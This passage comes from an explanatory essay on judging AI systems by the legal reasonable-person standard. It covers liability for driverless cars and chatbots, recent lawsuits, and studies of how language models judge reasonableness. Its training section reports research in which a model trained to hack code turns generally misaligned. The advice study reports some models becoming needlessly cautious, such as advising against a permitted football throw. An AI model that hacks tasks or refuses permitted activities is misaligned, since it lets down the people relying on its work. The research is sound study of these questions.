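For the same reason, nobody would have a negligence claim. But if the car had hit a patrol officer, the company would probably have to pay under Rane's approach, while the officer would bear the loss under Diamantis's. In Diamantis's favor, the people saved by safer cars matter as much as the officer, even though nobody can name them, and a company that fears large payouts may put fewer of those cars on the road. In Rane's favor, the officer didn't benefit from the millions of miles the cars drove without incident.

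The result also depends on what counts as the same type of conduct. The 80 percent figure is an average, so it doesn't measure how the cars compare with humans at freeway construction sites. If a court compared only how drivers behave when police are blocking the road, the car might fail Diamantis's test too, although a narrower category would have fewer accidents to count.

A safety record seems to be the better basis for deciding whether driverless cars should be on the road at all, while a single act seems to be the better basis for compensating someone the cars hit. Regulators still need to look at single acts, because a record includes only harm that has already happened. After the episode with the patrol cars, for example, regulators could keep the company's cars off freeways before anyone got hurt there.

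### A minimum or the full requirement

Diamantis complains that humans are too low a standard, which is a good objection to anyone who would excuse an AI for being only as careful as a person. But Rane asks for behavior *at least* as good as a reasonable person's, and ideally much better for police algorithms. Ayres and Balkin's rule against a reduced duty of care also sets a minimum. So all of them can accept that AI should sometimes do better than humans.

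Negligence law already holds people with special skills to a higher standard. A court could likewise expect a car with cameras on every side to detect a cyclist whom a human driver would miss.

Diamantis's standard is lower than Rane's in one respect. The combined rate includes crashes caused by people who drive drunk or text at the wheel, and a reasonable person does neither. An AI could therefore match the combined rate and still be more dangerous than a reasonable driver.

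Holding AI alone to a higher standard would, oddly, make a crash victim's chance of compensation depend on whether a person or a safer machine hit them. In the example with the swapped mileage, the maker of a system at 2.0 is liable for its crashes, while an ordinary careful human at 3 is not. This difference in treatment may be worth accepting to push companies to improve, but the higher standard could also encourage them to leave more of the driving to people.

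### The model or the company

An AI system has no money to pay damages, so in practice the law has to make a person or company pay. Ayres and Balkin put this at the center of their argument, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* assessed the airline's care rather than the chatbot's. Rane agrees that companies are responsible but also wants researchers to make the model itself behave reasonably.

These positions are compatible because a developer can train a model to behave reasonably whatever rule the courts use to decide who pays for harm. Similarly, a hospital trains its nurses to act as a reasonable nurse would, but if a nurse harms a patient, a court may apply a different test to decide whether the hospital has to pay.

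The model's behavior may also matter in court. Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents who act for a principal, as employees act for an employer. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless act even if it supervised the employee well. If courts treated AI this way, they would need a test for whether the program's act was careless, and the reasonable person standard is an obvious candidate. An employer can also be liable for its own poor training or supervision. In that kind of case, the program's behavior would be evidence of whether the company had been careless, and a company that had tested its model thoroughly might not have to pay for an unexpected failure.

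Under strict liability, the court wouldn't need to decide whether anyone had been careful. The company would still want its model to behave reasonably, because each injury would cost it money. But meeting that design goal wouldn't guarantee protection from liability, since a company might train a model well and then carelessly use it for work it can't do.

### What courts have decided

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide, sued a chatbot maker in federal court in Florida. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the company had negligently designed its chatbot and breached a duty not to harm minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let several tort claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law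 reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the company had been careless.

Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that constitutional protection for the output would probably defeat most negligence claims. It lists two other open questions: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and how to prove what caused a suicide.

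On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit against OpenAI proceed alongside a related state case, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Seeborg's ruling was procedural. It dealt with the overlap between the two cases and did not decide how much care OpenAI owed anyone.

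Other cases are still pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, by Tim Bernard and Justin Hendrix (2026), reports that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court could rule on that without deciding how careful a reasonable chatbot maker would have been.

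OpenAI has addressed the duty more directly in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a different suicide case, Google argues that chatbots are unsuitable for product liability claims because their output changes, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

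Some campaigners want Congress to settle the matter by statute. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney calls for a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and for safety evaluations whose results companies must publish. Maloney prefers prevention, with lawsuits available if it fails. Character.AI, the company that Setzer's mother sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay victims whichever standard a court applies.

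## Reasonableness as a target for training and testing models

A developer must decide what behavior to train an AI system toward, regardless of who pays for any harm the system causes. It could train the system to act reasonably, to follow the law as written, or to follow a statement of values that the developer writes itself. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), argues that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse instructions to break them. Anthropic published a statement of values in January 2026, a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains the reasons for its values and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

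Suppose a statute requires landlords to give 24 hours' notice before entering an apartment, and a landlord asks an AI agent to get rid of a tenant. If the agent only has to comply with that statute, it could schedule an inspection every day and give 24 hours' notice each time. The rule is predictable because everyone knows what 24 hours means, but it leaves a loophole until lawmakers add another rule.

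The reasonable person standard closes the loophole, because no reasonable landlord inspects an apartment every day. But it is less predictable, since the agent has to guess whether a monthly inspection would be acceptable, and a jury might later disagree. Its vagueness also creates another loophole, because an agent trained to please landlords could argue plausibly that weekly inspections are reasonable.

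A constitution can cover the case by stating that tenants are entitled to peace in their homes. It can also rank values for when they conflict, which makes the model's behavior somewhat easier to predict. But a company chooses those values and can rewrite them, whereas courts developed the reasonable person standard over many disputes in which both sides could argue.

The three options overlap. The law requires reasonable care, so an agent that follows the law sometimes has to judge what is reasonable. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. This resembles the higher standard that courts apply to doctors, although being "highly ethical" requires more than ordinary competence.

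Any of these approaches therefore needs a model that can judge reasonableness. Researchers have tested whether models can predict what people call reasonable, whether they give reasonable advice, and whether training can make them more reasonable. Success at prediction doesn't guarantee success at the other two, just as a con artist may predict very well what a reasonable customer will believe without being reasonable himself.

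### Predicting what people call reasonable

Patel and colleagues compared 500 people with 26 language models from six companies. They asked about 25 quantities, including the 13 from Tobia's 2018 survey. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times per question and was told to answer with a number and no reasoning.

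The models' typical answers mostly fell within the range of human answers. The two distributions still differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and very widely on four of them. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the number of significant results, because the tests count 20 answers from one model as if they came from 20 separate respondents. These are some of the median answers:

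| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models favor governments and corporations. The answers in the table fit that description, but others don't. For example, the models tended to accept a lower city fee for a demonstration permit, and fewer data breaches at a technology company, than people did. The researchers did not design the questions to detect such a bias, and they call the finding preliminary.

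The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Nearly all of the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide, and most gave $50 as a reasonable fee for a demonstration permit. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. One exception was immigrant detention, where half of the models' answers were at least 60 days from their median, compared with 8 days for people.

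Some of the models may have been recalling the law instead of judging what people would accept. Patel and colleagues doubt that training data contains the answers to these questions the way it contains the minimum age for a US senator. But two of the figures match American statutes. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. A match doesn't prove recall, and the statutory figure may be a sensible answer, since the instructions asked for the *legally* reasonable amount. Twenty-four hours was also the median answer in Tobia and colleagues' US sample, whether people estimated the average, ideal or reasonable notice. The 90-day figure is harder to reconcile with lay judgment.

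Patel and colleagues compared the models' pattern of answers across 25 questions with that of each demographic group. The models were closer to respondents who were white, male, at least 45 years old or college-educated, but the differences were small. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, similarity averaged 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The largest gap was for education, at 0.706 for college-educated respondents and 0.687 for the rest. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three questions.

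All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may answer differently. Christopher Buccafusco, the law professor on the team, called the study the start of research that will track AI behavior over time, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

### Custom, cost and a problem for Rane

A model could give the same number as a person for different reasons. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) therefore repeated the first of Jaeger's experiments on negligence to test which facts change a model's judgment.

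In Jaeger's original experiment, each participant judged four companies that had skipped a precaution. One company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides, and a man suffered burns in a crash. Jaeger varied whether 10 or 90 percent of companies in the same position would have bought the safer trucks, and whether the trucks cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000. The safer trucks would have prevented $50,000 of expected harm, so under the Hand formula the company was negligent only if the extra cost was $25,000. Jaeger combined each verdict with the participant's confidence in it to produce a score from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent).

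Arbel gave the cases to seven models. Each case went to a fresh session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The models played 99 invented people with specified ages, incomes and politics. The table shows how far each fact moved the average score:

| Change in the case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution instead of 10% | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | +1.1 (not significant) | +4.41 |

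Models and people both gave more weight to custom than to cost, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the only exception among the seven models. But custom affected the models about twice as strongly as it affected people, and cost about four times as strongly. When Arbel removed the invented identities, the effect of custom fell to 8.50 and the effect of cost rose to 6.75.

Arbel offers two explanations for the models' sensitivity to cost. They may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or people may also care a little about cost and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's second experiment counts against the second explanation. It used 111 new participants and a much stronger contrast, with precautions that cost either one-ninth or nine times the expected harm. Cost still made almost no difference, and the average score was slightly lower when the precaution was worth taking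 (13.5 against 13.7). The models seem to combine lay intuitions with some of what law students learn.

This is awkward for Rane, who says that the reasonable person is not the average person. If developers train models to match ordinary people's verdicts, the models will learn to treat carelessness more leniently when it is common. If most coding agents deleted files without checking for a backup, a judge who relies on custom would be more lenient with each of them. Arbel's models relied on custom even more than people did. As agents do more of the work, their habits could become the custom.

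Custom was not decisive for Jaeger's participants, though. When only 10 percent of companies would have taken the precaution, 49 percent of verdicts still went against the defendant, compared with 77 percent when most would have taken it. Even when the precaution was rare and too expensive to be worthwhile, 42 percent of participants found negligence. People evidently apply some further standard, or want the injured person to get compensation. Rane could ask developers to train models on court decisions that reject bad customs, such as *The T.J. Hooper*, but that would give up part of the standard's appeal, which is that ordinary people can supply the judgments.

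Arbel also repeated a study by Roseanna Sommers about a customer who buys something only to earn reward points. A clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more in that case. Like people, seven of eight models rated the lie about points as more important, and seven of eight rated consent higher for that lie.

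Mistral Medium came closest to people's judgments in the negligence study and Grok-4-Fast in the consent study, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model calibrated well for one legal question will be calibrated well for another. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. Identifying what matters may be enough for a company comparing two warning labels, but not for deciding whether an agent has been careful enough.

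### Giving advice about risky plans

There is less evidence about how models behave when someone might get hurt. In an informal test posted online, a researcher wrote five fictional requests for advice and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. The users wanted to:

- throw a football to a child in the stands
- put bags of broken glass in a dumpster
- stay indoors after lightning left a neighbor's tree leaning toward the neighbor's house
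- patch a friend's leaking roof without any apparent experience
- invite a third-grade class to use a new trampoline

Each request had two versions. One asked for the model's opinion, and the other said the user wanted to follow only negligence law. The researcher collected 100 answers per model to each version and scored them from 1 (advises against the plan) to 5 (approves it). Mentioning negligence law lowered the average score by 0.58 points. The researcher concluded that models don't apply negligence law by default, even when they have learned it.

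The scores support a more mixed conclusion. The researcher also gave a legal verdict on each plan, on the same scale: 4 for the football, 1 for the glass, 5 for staying indoors, 1 for the roof and 3 for the trampoline. GPT-5.2's average answers to the ordinary requests matched all five verdicts exactly. When the user mentioned negligence law, GPT-5.2 became too cautious about the football (2.61) and somewhat too cautious about the trampoline (2.59). Gemini's score for the football fell from 2.81 to 1, even further from the verdict of 4.

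Claude behaved as the researcher had expected. It approved of throwing away the glass (4.00) until the user mentioned negligence law, and then advised against it every time (1.00), pointing out the danger to sanitation workers. Mentioning the law barely helped Grok, which gave the roof repair about 4 with or without it, though the verdict was 1. A third model did better when the user didn't mention the law.

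Five scenarios and one person's legal verdicts are too little to rank the models. One of them, Claude, also helped score the answers, using examples the researcher had graded by hand. Newer models have since replaced all four. Most importantly, the models only gave advice. An agent might tell a user not to put broken glass in a dumpster and still do something similarly careless while carrying out a long task.

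The lightning case shows a limit of negligence law as a target. American law usually imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so someone who watches the tree lean toward the house and does nothing isn't liable. Most people would want an AI system to suggest phoning the neighbor, but a model that only avoids negligence might not.

### Training a model to be reasonable

Martin Kolář tried the standard in training. *Emergent Alignment* addresses the known problem that a model trained on a narrow bad task may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář trained Qwen3-4b, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, to hack code, and added a second training goal to keep the rest of its behavior ethical.

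During training, the model's answers went to a frozen copy of the same model, which labeled them ethical, neutral or unethical. For each bad answer, Kolář's system generated a better one. It then used the pair in direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. The two goals enter a single formula:

total loss = coding loss + 0.1 × preference loss.

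Training lowers the total. The small weight on the second term steers the model's behavior without stopping it from learning the coding task.

For the ethical label, Kolář mainly used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders. He then compared these with three alternatives: the same laws plus one protecting humanity as a whole, the teachings of Jesus, and the conduct of a reasonable, law-abiding person. A larger model scored the results for alignment based on answers to 24 harmless questions. The choice of ethical standard made a negligible difference.

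This is encouraging if the aim is to stop a model from becoming generally malicious, since any of the four standards would condemn obviously harmful answers. It is weak evidence about whether the reasonable person standard is better or worse than the others, because the trained model scored 91 out of 100 and a model without any protection scored 85, which left little room for differences between standards. The larger model also gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with.

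A better test would use questions on which the standards conflict, such as the one about the neighbor's tree. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction, while negligence law usually permits a bystander to do nothing. If models trained on the two standards gave the same advice about the tree, that would be evidence that the wording doesn't matter. Kolář also compared the four standards on only one small model and one kind of bad training, so larger models might respond differently to the wording.

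### Whose idea of reasonable

Kolář's method also has the small model judge itself, so whatever it already considers reasonable becomes the standard for its own training. The legal scholar Mayo Moran made a similar complaint about human judges in *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), which Arbel quotes, writing that the reasonable person often has "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge." Jurors may also use themselves as the standard. Arbel cites an experiment by Ain Simpson and colleagues (2020) in which people judging harmful acts relied more on what they would have done than on the legal standard.

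Using many people's judgments instead of one judge's would reduce this problem but not remove it. Arbel notes that models favor common views, which helps when a court wants to know what most consumers understand but can exclude minorities. Feminist scholars have long objected that the supposedly neutral reasonable person was in practice a reasonable *man*. Developers could ask a model to answer as members of different groups, but Arbel warns that these imitations become less accurate as the groups get more specific, and recommends consulting real people. Consulting real people is also needed in Rane's example, in which an AI system might mistake farmers for poachers.

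The cross-cultural survey by Tobia and colleagues is a partial answer to the objection. In every country except India, the amount people considered reasonable was usually between the average and the ideal, so developers may have some common standard to train toward. The pattern is weaker if amounts equal to the average or the ideal don't count as between them, holding for more than half of the quantities in eight countries, just under half in Lithuania and none in India.

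The amounts varied a lot between countries. The median reasonable number of loud events per year at a field near a quiet neighborhood was 20 in Italy and 10 in the United States. The median reasonable notice from a landlord was 48 hours in Germany and 24 in the United States. Tobia and colleagues warn against reading such gaps as differences in national attitudes, because some questions changed in translation and they recruited people differently in each country. The Colombian participants, for example, took part for extra credit, and the Lithuanians were on average under 20.

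So there is more evidence that people form the judgment in a shared way than that they reach the same answer. A developer would still have to decide whose practices and ideals a model should draw on. When asked in English, nearly all of Patel and colleagues' models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. If a chatbot gave that answer to a landlord in Berlin, the German participants would probably find the notice too short.

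Researchers could check whether models form the judgment the way people do by asking them for average, ideal and reasonable amounts, in several languages. Patel and colleagues asked models only for the reasonable amount. A model that passed would still need to learn how far an act must depart from the reasonable amount before people call it *unreasonable*, which Tobia and colleagues did not study. For example, if 24 hours' notice is reasonable, a court may still have to decide whether a landlord who gave 20 hours did anything wrong.
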